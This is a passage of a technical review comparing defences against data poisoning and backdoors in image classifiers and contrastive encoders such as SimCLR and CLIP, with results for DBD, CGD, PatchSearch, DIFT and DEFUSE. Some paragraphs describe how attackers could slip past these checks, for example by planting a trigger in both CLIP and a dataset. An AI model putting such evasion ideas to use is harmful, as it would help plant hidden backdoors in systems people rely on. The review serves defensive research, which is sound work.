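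Han's group tested seven label-preserving attacks. Three used no trigger and tried to make the model misclassify one chosen test image. Against these on CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. The attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. The other four were backdoor attacks. The researchers report that only SAGE suppressed these without discarding too much data. The one rival defense with significantly lower attack success rates left a classifier with less than 50% accuracy.

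Checking that images are clean may be harder than these results suggest. The paper cites a study in which 48 professional inspectors missed more than 86% of the poisoned images in which an attacker had changed the pixels but not the labels. In the same study, a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one detector perform worse than chance. ASD tolerated three poisoned images in its own tests, but if inspectors miss most such images, a defender cannot be sure that even ten images per class are clean.

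## What is lost in accuracy, features and computing time

If inspectors cannot reliably certify that even a small set of images is clean, a defender has good reason to train the encoder without labels, but this lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the classifier that Huang and colleagues trained on a frozen SimCLR encoder was about 82% accurate, compared with about 95% for an undefended network. DBD's last stage, which adjusts the whole network using half of the labels, raises accuracy to between 91% and 92%.

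### How much of the gap comes from short training

Much of the 13-point gap probably comes from DBD training its encoder for only 100 epochs. Chen, Luo and Li trained a ResNet-50 on clean CIFAR-10 images with SimCLR's loss, and a linear classifier on its features reached 87.4% accuracy with 100 epochs of training, 91.0% with 200, 93.0% with 400 and 93.9% with 800. *Unsupervised visualization of image datasets using contrastive learning* (2022) reports 93% after 1,000 epochs with ResNet-18, the network DBD uses.

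Newer methods have not changed these figures much. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning As Neural Manifold Packing* (2025) lists 90.74% for SimCLR, 92.10% for Barlow Twins and 92.58% for BYOL, all with ResNet-18, and 90.21% for the method it introduces. The two ResNet-18 figures for SimCLR differ by more than 2 points, so a small difference between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

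On CIFAR-10, a frozen encoder with enough training comes within 2 to 4 points of supervised accuracy, about as close as DBD gets after all three stages. A defender could train the encoder for longer, keep it frozen and skip the third stage, so that no false label reached it. Huang's group did not report results for that version. Its accuracy would probably be somewhat lower than the figures above, because they come from clean images with correct labels.

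On ImageNet, the accuracy gap between self-supervised and supervised training depends on the size of the network. Chen and colleagues found that SimCLR trailed supervised training by 6.8 points with a standard ResNet-50 and by 1.8 points with one four times as wide. Grill and colleagues found that BYOL came within 0.4 points with wide networks but was 1.5 to 1.8 points behind on several deeper ones. Most tests of DBD use the small ResNet-18, where one would expect a larger gap.

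### What labels tell the encoder

In supervised training, labels determine which differences between pictures matter. SimCLR has no labels, so this depends on its augmentations. Shifting a picture's colours at random and training the encoder to match the two versions encourages it to ignore colour, even if colour is what separates two species of bird. Flipping pictures similarly encourages it to treat left-pointing and right-pointing arrows alike. Some of this information survives because the features are taken from before the projection head, but the loss does not require the encoder to keep it.

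In *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, Cole, Yang and colleagues (2021) measured the loss in accuracy on datasets that differ in how similar their classes look. They trained SimCLR on a million images from each dataset, then trained a linear classifier on its features using all the labels.

| Dataset | Classes | SimCLR | Supervised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 | 365 kinds of scene | 50.1% | 53.9% | 3.8 points |
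| ImageNet | 1,000 kinds of object and animal | 64.4% | 74.1% | 9.7 points |
| iNat21 | 10,000 species of plant and animal | 49.3% | 79.1% | 29.8 points |

The supervised networks had the advantage of training on every image, 2.7 million in the case of iNat21. But doubling SimCLR's training set from 500,000 to a million images usually added only 1 or 2 points, so more images would be unlikely to close a 30-point gap. BYOL did better than SimCLR on iNat21 but still trailed the supervised network by about 25 points.

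The same study then merged the species into increasingly broad groups and rescored the predictions. The two kinds of network were about equally accurate at the level of kingdoms, such as plants and animals, but the difference in accuracy grew as the groups became finer. SimCLR's transfer tests show a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues took encoders trained on ImageNet and fitted linear classifiers for 12 other datasets. The supervised ResNet-50 was better on all 12, by margins ranging from 0.4 points for textures to about 16 for bird species and car models.

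Cole's group doubted that colour distortion was the whole explanation, because SimCLR's augmentations were designed for ImageNet, yet contrastive accuracy also fell faster than supervised accuracy on ImageNet's finer classes. This objection is reasonable but not decisive, because augmentations that raise average accuracy on ImageNet could still harm the classes that depend on colour. The group's hypothesis is that subtle details rarely help to tell two random pictures apart, so the contrastive loss does little to make the encoder learn them.

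Another of their experiments fits this idea. When they halved the resolution of the training pictures and tested on sharp ones, SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 15 points. At a quarter of the resolution, it fell by about 34 points. Supervised training lost much less accuracy under the same treatment.

### Easy features crowd out harder ones

An encoder may also miss a feature that every augmentation preserves if an easier feature is enough to tell the images apart. For example, Chen, Luo and Li put two handwritten digits on one canvas and found that a large digit stopped SimCLR from learning a small one. They also varied the temperature in the loss. The table gives accuracy on the small digit, which was always 20 pixels wide.

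| Width of the other digit | Supervised | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| 50 pixels | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% |

A low temperature delays the failure because it makes the loss concentrate on the negatives most similar to the image, which the encoder can't separate by the large digit alone. But it can also make the encoder represent other features worse. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* uses artificial images that vary in colour, texture and shape. With a high temperature, the encoder represented colour well but texture and shape badly, and a low temperature reversed this. A defender can therefore influence which features the encoder learns, but has to know in advance which ones the classes depend on.

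*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) gives a theoretical reason. An encoder that outputs too few numbers to represent every feature keeps those that vary most across the dataset, so an irrelevant feature displaces the one that defines the class if the irrelevant feature varies more. For example, if there is room for two features and pictures of warblers differ most in background and lighting, the encoder leaves out the stripe above the eye that identifies the species. Increasing the number of outputs reduced the problem in the paper's experiments, and according to its analysis, the problem is largely due to too few outputs, poor augmentations or both.

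*Learning the Unlearned* (2024) still found this problem when it overlaid digits on CIFAR images. Both SimCLR and MoCo v2 learned the digits better than the objects.

### Rare and similar classes

Most of this loss is not visible on CIFAR-10, because classes such as frogs and ships differ in almost every respect. A defender training a model to distinguish 200 bird species should expect to lose more accuracy than DBD's 2 to 3.5 points.

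DBD's filter could lower accuracy further. Suppose the encoder gives two species of warbler nearly the same features, so that the classifier assigns each a probability of 0.5. With the constants used earlier, the symmetric loss for a correctly labelled warbler is about 2.07, compared with 0.21 for an easy image whose label gets a probability of 0.95. DBD keeps the labels with the lowest losses, so if half of the dataset is easy, it discards the warblers' labels. MixMatch then predicts new labels for the warblers from the same features, which barely distinguish the two species.

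Rare classes have a similar problem, although Cole and colleagues did not test them separately. If a class makes up 0.1% of the data, a batch of 512 images contains at least one of its images only about 40% of the time, so in most batches features peculiar to that class do nothing to lower the loss. A rare class also has few labels to lose, and Cole's group found that classifiers on self-supervised features need many. With 50,000 labelled images, SimCLR trailed full supervision by about 11 points on Places365, 23 on ImageNet and 58 on iNat21, where 50,000 images is five per species.

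*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* reports that DBD's accuracy on 43 kinds of traffic sign averaged 90.8%, compared with 97.4% without a defence. Many signs differ only in a number or the direction of an arrow. ASD, which also finishes with MixMatch training using half of the labels, reached 97.0%, so discarding labels can't fully explain DBD's loss. The difference may come from DBD's encoder or from ASD's extra step for recovering difficult images. On the ImageNet subset, DBD lost no accuracy.

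Weak features may also weaken the protection. DBD relies on the encoder placing frogs far from cats, so that a stamped frog labelled "cat" stands out. If an attacker stamps one species of warbler and labels it as another, the false label fits the encoder's features almost as well as the true one. Huang's group did not test such an attack, since their poisoned images came from all the classes other than the target.

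### Computing time

Huang and colleagues estimate that SimCLR takes about 4 times as much computing time as ordinary supervised training, the second stage 0.6 times as much and MixMatch twice as much. Gao's group measured the time each stage took, and their figures are in the table, converted to hours.

| Dataset | DBD, encoder | DBD, classifier | DBD, MixMatch | DBD, total | ASD, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
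| CIFAR-10 | 8.3 | 0.02 | 4.4 | 12.7 | 2.8 |
| Traffic signs | 6.4 | 0.02 | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 50.0 | 0.1 | 11.9 | 62.0 | 7.5 |

DBD took more than 8 times as long as ASD on the ImageNet subset and between 4 and 5 times as long on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-10, training the encoder took about twice as long as MixMatch, as Huang's estimate implies. The classifier stage took 80 seconds, much less than the estimate of 0.6 implies. That estimate probably compares the time for single epochs.

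At this speed, training the CIFAR-10 encoder for 1,000 epochs instead of 100 to close the accuracy gap would take about 83 hours. The last stage is easier to shorten. When Gao's group replaced DBD's filter with ASD's final split after ten epochs of MixMatch, that stage needed 25 epochs instead of 190. Against BadNets, accuracy stayed above 91% and the attack success rate stayed below 4%.

### Borrowing an encoder

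A defender could avoid the stage that takes the most computing time by using an encoder that someone else has trained. But an encoder works best on the kind of pictures it was trained on. When Cole and colleagues used a SimCLR encoder trained on ImageNet to classify iNat21 species, it scored 37.3%, 12 points less than one trained on iNat21. An encoder trained on satellite images scored 18.7%.

CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures and their captions, covers a much wider range of images. Contrastive training teaches it to give a picture and its caption similar features. It can then classify a picture without further training by comparing the picture's features with those of each class name.

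Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, use an open version of CLIP to check the labels. Their method, CGD, first trains an ordinary network on the poisoned dataset, backdoor included. It then gives every image $x$ with label $y$ two scores:

$$S_{\text{CLIP}} = -\log p_{\text{CLIP}}(y \mid x), \qquad S_{\text{net}} = -\log p_{\text{net}}(y \mid x)$$

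Here $p_{\text{CLIP}}$ and $p_{\text{net}}$ are the probabilities that CLIP and the ordinary network assign to the label, with the network's taken after five epochs. If CLIP gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.01 for a stamped frog, the frog's CLIP score is 4.6, while a real cat at 0.9 scores 0.11. CLIP also gives the label a high probability for a cat with CTRL's pattern, but the ordinary network learns the pattern quickly and gives the label an unusually high probability, so the image's network score is suspiciously low.

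CGD flags images that rank in the top 10% on CLIP's score or the bottom 10% on the network's. It treats an image as clean if it is outside both the top 20% on CLIP's score and the bottom 20% on the network's. It then adjusts the network with three losses. The first teaches it the labels of the clean set, the second makes it unlearn the labels of the flagged set, and the third moves its predictions on the flagged set towards CLIP's. Because the cut-offs are ranks, CGD flags at least 5,000 CIFAR-10 images even if none are poisoned. CLIP's predictions give the network something better to learn from those images. The average attack success rate was 0.1% with all three losses and 53.5% without the third.

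On CIFAR-10, CGD took 1,154 seconds, 997 of them spent training the ordinary network. This excludes the time others had already spent training CLIP. DBD took 26,971 seconds, 27 times as long as ordinary training. The table shows attack success rates for 8 of the 11 attacks that Xu's group tested. The attacker altered 5% of the dataset, which for the label-preserving attacks means half of the target class.

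| Attack | Attacker changes | No defence | DBD | ASD | CGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | images and labels | 93.8% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Blended | images and labels | 99.8% | 100% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| WaNet | images and labels | 96.9% | 2.6% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| CTRL | images | 95.9% | 57.8% | 89.3% | 0.1% |
| SIG | images | 93.9% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| Label-consistent | images | 98.4% | 98.3% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
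| FLIP | labels | 99.2% | 1.6% | 62.2% | 0.5% |
| GCB | labels | 100% | 6.9% | 100% | 0.0% |

CGD's accuracy averaged 93.2% over all 11 attacks, slightly higher than DBD's 91.7%.

Li's study tested only DBD's filter, while the CTRL row covers the full pipeline. It lowered the attack's success rate but left it above 50%, as expected if nothing in the dataset contradicts the link between the pattern and the target class. The attacker altered five times as many images as in Li's main experiments, and the researchers who ran the test have a competing defence. They also report 98.3% for the label-consistent attack, compared with Huang's 0.34%, so another group needs to repeat the CTRL test.

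Training an encoder without labels helps against FLIP and GCB. These attacks change only labels and leave every training image untouched, so the encoder learns from clean data. DBD kept the success rate of both attacks below 7%, while ASD, which is much faster, failed against them.

CGD depends on CLIP recognising the pictures. Xu and colleagues tested it against three attacks on 17 datasets and report one failure, on photographs of house numbers, where CLIP was right only 13.4% of the time and guessing would give 10%. The BPP attack, which reduces the number of colours in an image, still succeeded 100% of the time on that dataset. It also succeeded 12.4% of the time on a dataset of pet breeds, although CLIP classified those well. Elsewhere, CGD worked even when CLIP was inaccurate. When the researchers added noise to CLIP's output until it was right only 11.6% of the time on CIFAR-100, where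 guessing would give 1%, CGD still held attacks to 5% or less.

*Learning the Unlearned* found that CLIP gives very similar features to pictures whose objects face in different directions, so it may be unreliable for judging labels that depend on direction.

### When the borrowed encoder is poisoned

A defender who uses CLIP still has to trust an unchecked dataset, the one CLIP was trained on. In their survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) report that Carlini and Terzis planted backdoors in contrastive models by poisoning less than 0.1% of the training data.

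Attacks on supervised models can also use very few poisoned samples. The Blended attack on a supervised face recognition network used 115 images in about 600,000, or 0.02%. The contrast is therefore less clear than in the survey, according to which contrastive models often need orders of magnitude fewer poisoned samples than supervised ones. Poisoning a small share of a huge dataset can also be a lot of work for the attacker, since 0.1% of CLIP's 400 million pairs is 400,000.

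The harm from a poisoned encoder depends on how the defender uses it. A classifier built directly on its features inherits the backdoor, and in Li's tests, fine-tuning the whole network removed little of it. CGD uses CLIP only to judge labels and guide the unlearning, so less of a backdoor in CLIP can carry over. Xu's group tested CGD with a backdoored CLIP model whose trigger was either different from the dataset's, the same but aimed at another class, or the same and aimed at the same class. In all three cases, neither backdoor succeeded more than 0.6% of the time, and accuracy stayed above 92%.

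The test used only the simple BadNets patch. In the hardest case, a poisoned CLIP also classifies a stamped frog as a cat, so its score does not flag the image, and CGD has to rely on the ordinary network's unusual confidence. That works for a patch, which a network learns quickly, but it evidently did not work for BPP on the house numbers, where CLIP was little better than guessing. An attacker who planted a BPP-like trigger in both datasets might therefore get past both checks.

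A defender could make this harder by using two encoders trained on different data. CGD also worked when Xu's group replaced CLIP with similar models, with an average attack success rate of 2.3% for SigLIP and 1.5% for ImageBind. But they tested each model separately, and web-trained encoders may have some of the same poisoned pages in their training data.

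## Whether poisoned images can be found without labels

A defender who cannot trust an encoder trained by someone else must either find the poisoned images in the dataset or train on them and repair the encoder afterwards. Filters that compare an image's label with its neighbours' labels are of little use if the attacker has altered only pictures of cats, because those labels are correct. Many detectors designed for supervised training look for side effects of the backdoor: the network learns poisoned images unusually quickly, and their features lie apart from those of clean images with the same label. Both signs are much weaker in contrastive training.

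### Why detectors for supervised training fail

ABL (anti-backdoor learning) sets aside the images whose loss falls fastest and then trains the network to unlearn them. In their follow-up study, Li and colleagues applied the same rule to the contrastive loss on CIFAR-10, where 500 of the 50,000 images carried a CTRL-type pattern.

| Share of dataset set aside | Poisoned images found, supervised training | Poisoned images found, contrastive training |
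|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 39.6% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 56.0% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 63.6% |

The 2.4% is 12 images, and picking 500 images at random would find about 5. Li's group attributed the improvement in the lower rows mainly to the small number of poisoned images, but a random 5% of the dataset would contain only 5% of them, rather than 39.6%. Poisoned images therefore seem somewhat easier to learn than average. This helps a defender little, because discarding a fifth of the dataset would still leave 182 poisoned images.

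Activation clustering splits the features of each class into two groups and scores how well the two groups separate. The defender assumes that the class with the highest score is the target and that its smaller group is the poisoned images. After SimCLR training, the real target class scored lower than some clean classes, so the method picked a clean class as the target.

SCAn (statistical contamination analyser) looks for a class whose features are better described as two groups than as one. It needs some clean images to estimate how features normally vary, and Li's group used 1,000. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of clean images, SCAn found 66.5% of the images with the CTRL-type pattern after supervised training and 28.0% after contrastive training. For a patch, the figures were 71.8% and 63.3%, a much smaller drop. Half of the images in this test were poisoned, far more than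 a defender would normally face.

Detectors that examine the finished classifier did no better. STRIP overlays other pictures on an image and checks whether the prediction stays unusually stable. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 1.1% of the triggered images, which is no better than guessing. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor when its anomaly score exceeds 2. Its scores for the contrastive attacks were 0.72 with the pattern and 1.09 with a patch, so it missed both. But the pattern's score was only 1.47 even after supervised training, so this failure reflects the trigger more than contrastive learning.

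### Density filtering

Li's group did find one sign of poisoning that remains in a SimCLR encoder's features, where triggered images lay much closer to one another than the clean images of any class did. This is compatible with entanglement, because the entanglement ratio in the follow-up study counts how many of a clean cat image's nearest neighbours are triggered images, not how close the triggered images lie to one another. Triggered images could form a tight cluster beside or among the clean cat images and still often be their nearest neighbours.

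The resulting defence needs neither labels nor clean images. The defender trains an encoder on the whole dataset, computes every image's features, and runs DBSCAN, which groups points in crowded regions. The defender then deletes the densest clusters and trains a new encoder on the rest. DBSCAN has two settings, the distance within which two images count as neighbours and the minimum number of images needed to form a cluster. The table gives results for SimCLR on CIFAR-10.

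| Poisoning rate | Minimum cluster size | Poisoned images found | Clean images deleted | Attack success rate after retraining | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% | 13.3% | 80.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% | 43.8% | 81.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% | 19.9% | 77.8% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 59.8% | 78.1% |

At 1% poisoning, the attack success rate was 98.3% without a defence. A model with no backdoor scores about 10%, so 13.3% is close to a complete success for the defence. The filter missed 3.4% of the poisoned images, or 17. In Wang's supervised experiment, about 32 missed images were enough for a success rate of 68.9%, while 30 missed images here (the third row) gave 19.9%. The triggers differ, but the comparison suggests that contrastive training tolerates a few missed images better than supervised training does. With 55 missed images (the last row),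 the success rate rose to 59.8%.

The results depend heavily on the minimum cluster size, and a defender who doesn't know which images are poisoned can't directly check whether it is set well. OPTICS, a clustering algorithm that is less sensitive to its settings, found 99.6% of the poisoned images at the 1% poisoning rate and deleted no clean ones. It took an hour and a half instead of ten seconds, but that is still modest compared with the hours it takes to train an encoder.

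Density filtering assumes that poisoned images clump together, which an attacker could try to prevent by varying the trigger from image to image. It doesn't assume anything about the trigger's shape, and Li's group developed it using a trigger without a patch.

Li's group added a repair step for cases where the filter misses too many poisoned images. It removes the encoder's channels (groups of weights that each compute one feature map) that could most amplify small changes in their input. The pruning itself needs no images, but choosing how much to prune does, because the group measured accuracy and set the cut-off where it starts to drop sharply. In the 43.8% case, pruning the retrained model lowered the attack success rate to 12.6% and accuracy to 79.6%. The safe range for the cut-off was much narrower than for a supervised network.

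### Searching for the patch

If the trigger is a patch, a defender can look for the patch itself. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced PatchSearch, which uses neither labels nor trusted images. It trains an encoder on the poisoned dataset and sorts the images into 1,000 clusters by their features. For a given image, it uses a heat map to find the square that most influenced which cluster the image was placed in. It pastes this square on 1,000 other images and counts how many move to the first image's cluster. A trigger should move many more of them than an ordinary piece of an image, such as part of a dog's ear.

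To save computation, PatchSearch scores only about 8,000 of the 127,000 images in ImageNet-100. It scores two images from each cluster, drops the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, and repeats until no clusters remain. It then pastes the 20 most suspicious squares onto training images, trains a small classifier to recognise images containing them, and deletes every image the classifier flags.

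When half of the target class's images carried Saha's patches, PatchSearch removed about 98% of the poisoned images. About half of the images it removed were clean, but there were fewer than 1,000 of these. The group compared PatchSearch with i-CutMix, which adapts the image-pasting augmentation CutMix for contrastive learning. The table gives attack success rates averaged over ten target classes.

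| Encoder | Poisoning rate | No defence | i-CutMix | PatchSearch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3, vision transformer | 0.5% | 34.5% | 4.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| MoCo v3, vision transformer | 1% | 51.2% | 8.8% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| BYOL, ResNet-18 | 0.5% | 42.0% | 7.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| MoCo v2, ResNet-18 | 0.5% | 14.2% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

i-CutMix does well for a method that makes no attempt to find anything, and it raised the clean accuracy of the MoCo v3 encoder from 70.6% to 75.6%. What the program pastes turns out to be important. In a test with one target class, pieces of other images cut the number of false positives from 1,412 to 268, but black boxes left it at 1,333 and random noise at 1,480. Tejankar and colleagues think that pasted pieces of real images force the encoder to judge the whole picture instead of one small region.

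PatchSearch works only if the encoder has learned the backdoor well. The attack on MoCo v2 was too weak for the search to detect, so the figure in the last row comes from a dataset cleaned with the MoCo v3 encoder. A defender should therefore search with whichever encoder is easiest to attack, even if the final encoder will be different. Running PatchSearch on a clean dataset does little harm. It deleted about 5% of the images and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

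The group say the method is only for patch triggers and assumes the trigger is smaller than the objects in the pictures. CTRL's pattern is spread across the whole image, so no square cut from the image would contain all of it.

Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, kept most of this procedure but replaced the heat map. Their method, PoisonCAM, covers a random square of the image 256 times and checks each time whether the image changes cluster. Hiding the trigger on a poisoned picture should send it back to the cluster it belongs in. The program scores each pixel by

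$$A = \frac{\sum_j m_j\, a_j}{\sum_j m_j},$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if mask $j$ covers the pixel and 0 otherwise. The number $a_j$ is 1 if the mask changed the image's cluster, and otherwise lies between 0 and 1 according to how far the image ended up from its cluster's centre. If ten masks cover a pixel, eight of them change the cluster and the other two score 0.2, the pixel scores 0.84.

At a poisoning rate of 0.5% on ImageNet-100, PoisonCAM found 98.7% of the poisoned images, and 49.3% of the images it deleted were poisoned. PatchSearch found 84.4% of the poisoned images when Qian's group ran it on the same data, and 5.4% of the images it deleted were poisoned. After retraining, the average attack success rate was 0.7% for PoisonCAM and 4.8% for PatchSearch.

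PoisonCAM's advantage over PatchSearch may be smaller than it looks. In the same setting, Tejankar's group had reported that PatchSearch found 98.8% of the poisoned images with a precision of 48.3%, which almost exactly matches PoisonCAM's result. Qian's group used the published code but trained their own encoders, so PatchSearch's results may vary a lot between runs. Most of the 4.8% average attack success rate after PatchSearch comes from two target classes, laptop (24.5%) and pirate ship (15.1%). PoisonCAM also assumes that hiding one small square removes the trigger, and Qian's group tested it only on patch triggers.

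A defender can often start searching for poisoned images long before training ends, because the backdoor can form early. With laptop as the target, the encoder produced 2,390 false positives after 60 of 200 epochs, close to the final 2,593, although its clean accuracy was still 17 points below its final level. With goose as the target, it had produced only about a third of the final number by then.

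### Finding poisoned images during training

DIFT (density-based identification and fine-tuning) makes use of this. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DIFT*, check the features after every epoch and pick out the images in the most crowded regions, measured by the distance to each image's $k$-th nearest neighbour. Some clean images also lie in crowded regions. To tell them apart, the method uses ten clean images from each class as anchors and computes

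$$\text{MinDist}(x) = \min_i \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert x - a_{i,j} \rVert,$$

where $x$ is a candidate's features, $a_{i,j}$ is anchor $j$ of class $i$, and $n$ is the number of anchors per class. A clean image should be close to the anchors of at least one class. Poisoned images turned out to be far from the anchors of every class, which suggests that the clump lies beside the target class and not in the middle of it.

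The program keeps only the candidates that turn up epoch after epoch. Once that set is stable, it adds similar images, because the first steps miss poisoned images at the edge of the clump. It then tunes the encoder on the images it has found, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\sqrt{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 + \epsilon} \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i \lVert x_i\rVert^2.$$

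Here the $x_i$ are the features of the $n$ suspected images, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the suspected images apart, breaking up the clump, and the second keeps their features from growing without limit. Training then continues on the rest of the dataset.

The tuning step is needed because deleting poisoned images halfway through training does not undo what the encoder has already learned from them. Without tuning, CTRL still succeeded 86.4% of the time with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, even though the encoder spent the rest of its training on the filtered data.

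The table gives attack success rates for CTRL at a poisoning rate of 1%. The middle columns show results for the two defences from Li's study, which Zhu's group ran for comparison.

| Dataset | Training method | No defence | Density filter | Density filter and pruning | DIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 99.0% | 47.4% | 13.1% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 98.4% | 52.4% | 27.7% | 1.5% |
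| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 96.2% | 74.7% | 35.3% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | BYOL | 96.0% | 63.0% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 49.1% | 37.1% | 19.2% | 5.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 53.8% | 41.6% | 22.3% | 3.6% |

DIFT lowered accuracy by less than half a point on CIFAR-10 and by a little over 4 points on ImageNet-100. These are the best published results against a trigger without a patch, but the comparison with the density filter probably overstates DIFT's advantage. The density filter's 47.4% is close to what Li's group got with the worse of its two settings, while the better setting had reached 13.3%. The density filter also had no clean images to work with.

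DIFT needs 100 clean images with known classes for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet-100, so it isn't strictly label-free. It is about as demanding as ASD, and the defender has the same difficulty making sure those images are clean.

Zhu and colleagues also try to explain with a theorem why poisoned images bunch together. Their bound on the distance between features contains the term $(1-\gamma^2)D + \gamma^2 D/C$, where $D$ is the maximum distance between two images, $\gamma$ is the poisoning rate and $C$ is the factor by which the trigger shrinks the difference between images. At a poisoning rate of 1%, $\gamma^2$ is 0.0001, so even an infinitely strong trigger lowers this term by only 0.01%. The theorem therefore explains very little at realistic rates, and the evidence that poisoned images bunch together comes from measurements.

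The group report that DIFT also works against Saha's patch and CorruptEncoder. Their main tests did not include the bi-level trigger or Noisy Alignment.

### Repairing the encoder

A defender can also accept a poisoned encoder and try to remove the backdoor afterwards. Saha and colleagues proposed doing this through distillation when they introduced their attack. They train a second encoder, the student, to imitate the poisoned one on clean, unlabelled images. For each image, both encoders compute its similarity to a set of other images, and the student is trained to reproduce the poisoned encoder's pattern of similarities. The clean images don't contain the trigger, so the student has no examples from which to learn the trigger's effect.

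Tejankar's group compared distillation with PatchSearch, using MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100 with every image of the target class patched.

| Defence | Clean images needed | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 50.1% | 34.0% |
| Distillation | 25% of the dataset | 44.6% | 0.8% |
| Distillation | 10% | 38.3% | 0.9% |
| Distillation | 5% | 32.1% | 1.1% |
| PatchSearch | none | 49.4% | 1.0% |

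Distillation with few images still removes the backdoor, but the student learns much less about everything else. A quarter of this dataset is about 32,000 images, and a defender with that many trustworthy images would have less need for the rest. In principle the method should work for any trigger, since it doesn't involve searching for one, but these results cover only patch triggers.

*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to repair a poisoned encoder using only 5% of the training data, which must again be clean. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged. The method uses this to make a reordered copy of the poisoned encoder whose weights differ as much as possible from the original's. It then trains a curve of intermediate encoders between the two, using only the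 clean images. Encoders partway along the curve have to relearn ordinary features, but not the backdoor, from those images. A second curve, back towards the original, recovers some of the lost accuracy.

The tests used SimCLR encoders that BadEncoder had backdoored by changing their weights directly. In six tests, the attack success rate fell from about 99% to between 1.7% and 10.3%. Accuracy fell by up to 8 points, though it rose by one point in one test.

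*Rethinking the Necessity of Labels in Backdoor Removal* proposes a repair that works on unlabelled images. It searches for small changes to an image that raise the contrastive loss as much as possible. In a poisoned encoder, the changed images resemble triggered ones in feature space, so the defender can use them in place of a trigger they have never seen. The method then tunes the encoder to resist such changes. According to the paper, this works about as well as repairs that use labels, or better, on encoders trained with and without supervision. An advantage of the method is that it assumes nothing about the trigger's shape, though a large patch is a very different change from a small adjustment to every pixel.

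### Screening images at test time

The last option is to leave the encoder as it is and check each picture submitted to it. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) does this by tuning a public image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to draw a picture from the suspect encoder's features alone. Given the features of a frog picture, the generator draws a frog if the encoder is working normally, but a cat if a trigger has pushed the features towards cats. A second encoder that the defender trusts, by default the public model DINOv2, then computes features for both the original and the drawing, and a low cosine similarity between them marks the original as suspicious. Comparing pixels worked much worse, because the suspect encoder's features don't record where things are in the picture and the drawing never matches the original exactly.

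The defender doesn't need labels or knowledge of the trigger, but does need images to tune the generator. Chen's group used unpoisoned images from the 900 ImageNet classes outside ImageNet-100, and found that adding up to 30,000 triggered images made little difference.

| Attack | Trigger | Triggered images found | Share of flagged images that were triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha's patch | patch | 85.2% | 81.0% |
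| CTRL, on a CLIP encoder | faint pattern | 75.5% | 77.0% |
| Bi-level trigger | faint fitted pattern | 86.8% | 81.4% |
| BadEncoder | patch, planted through the weights | 93.4% | 84.3% |
| BadCLIP | adversarial noise, planted through the weights | 92.2% | 83.2% |

The bi-level result is the most valuable, because that trigger is among the strongest that need only poisoned data, and few other defences have been tested against it. Another density-based detector, designed for CLIP, scored no better than chance against Saha's patch, CTRL and the bi-level trigger. That detector looks for outliers instead of tight clumps, so its failure doesn't refute Li's and Zhu's findings, but it shows that a different measure of density can fail to separate poisoned images from clean ones.

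The figures in the right-hand column depend on how common triggered images are. The rival method's chance-level scores of about 50% imply that half of the test images carried a trigger. In that case, DEFUSE wrongly flagged about 23% of clean images in the CTRL test. If only 1 in 100 submitted pictures carried the trigger, about 3% of the flagged pictures would carry it, and the defender would reject nearly a quarter of honest users' pictures.

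Chen's group ran a harder test of this kind on training data. They poisoned 1% of a dataset, let each method delete at most 10% of it, and retrained. Against Saha's patch, DEFUSE found 43.8% of the poisoned images, and the attack success rate fell only from 51.2% to 49.1%. PatchSearch without its final classifier found 23.1%. Adding a classifier trained using 10,000 clean images raised both methods' detection rates above 98% and cut the attack success rate below 1%. Against BadCLIP, whose trigger is noise, PatchSearch found only 17.8% even with the classifier, which supports its designers' warning about patches. DEFUSE with the classifier found 99.9%. The group did not report this test for CTRL or the bi-level trigger.

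An attacker who knows about DEFUSE can add a further perturbation to make the drawing resemble the original. This lowered the detector's AUROC to 0.78, meaning it had a 78% chance of ranking a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Adding random noise to the submitted images brought the AUROC back to 0.90.

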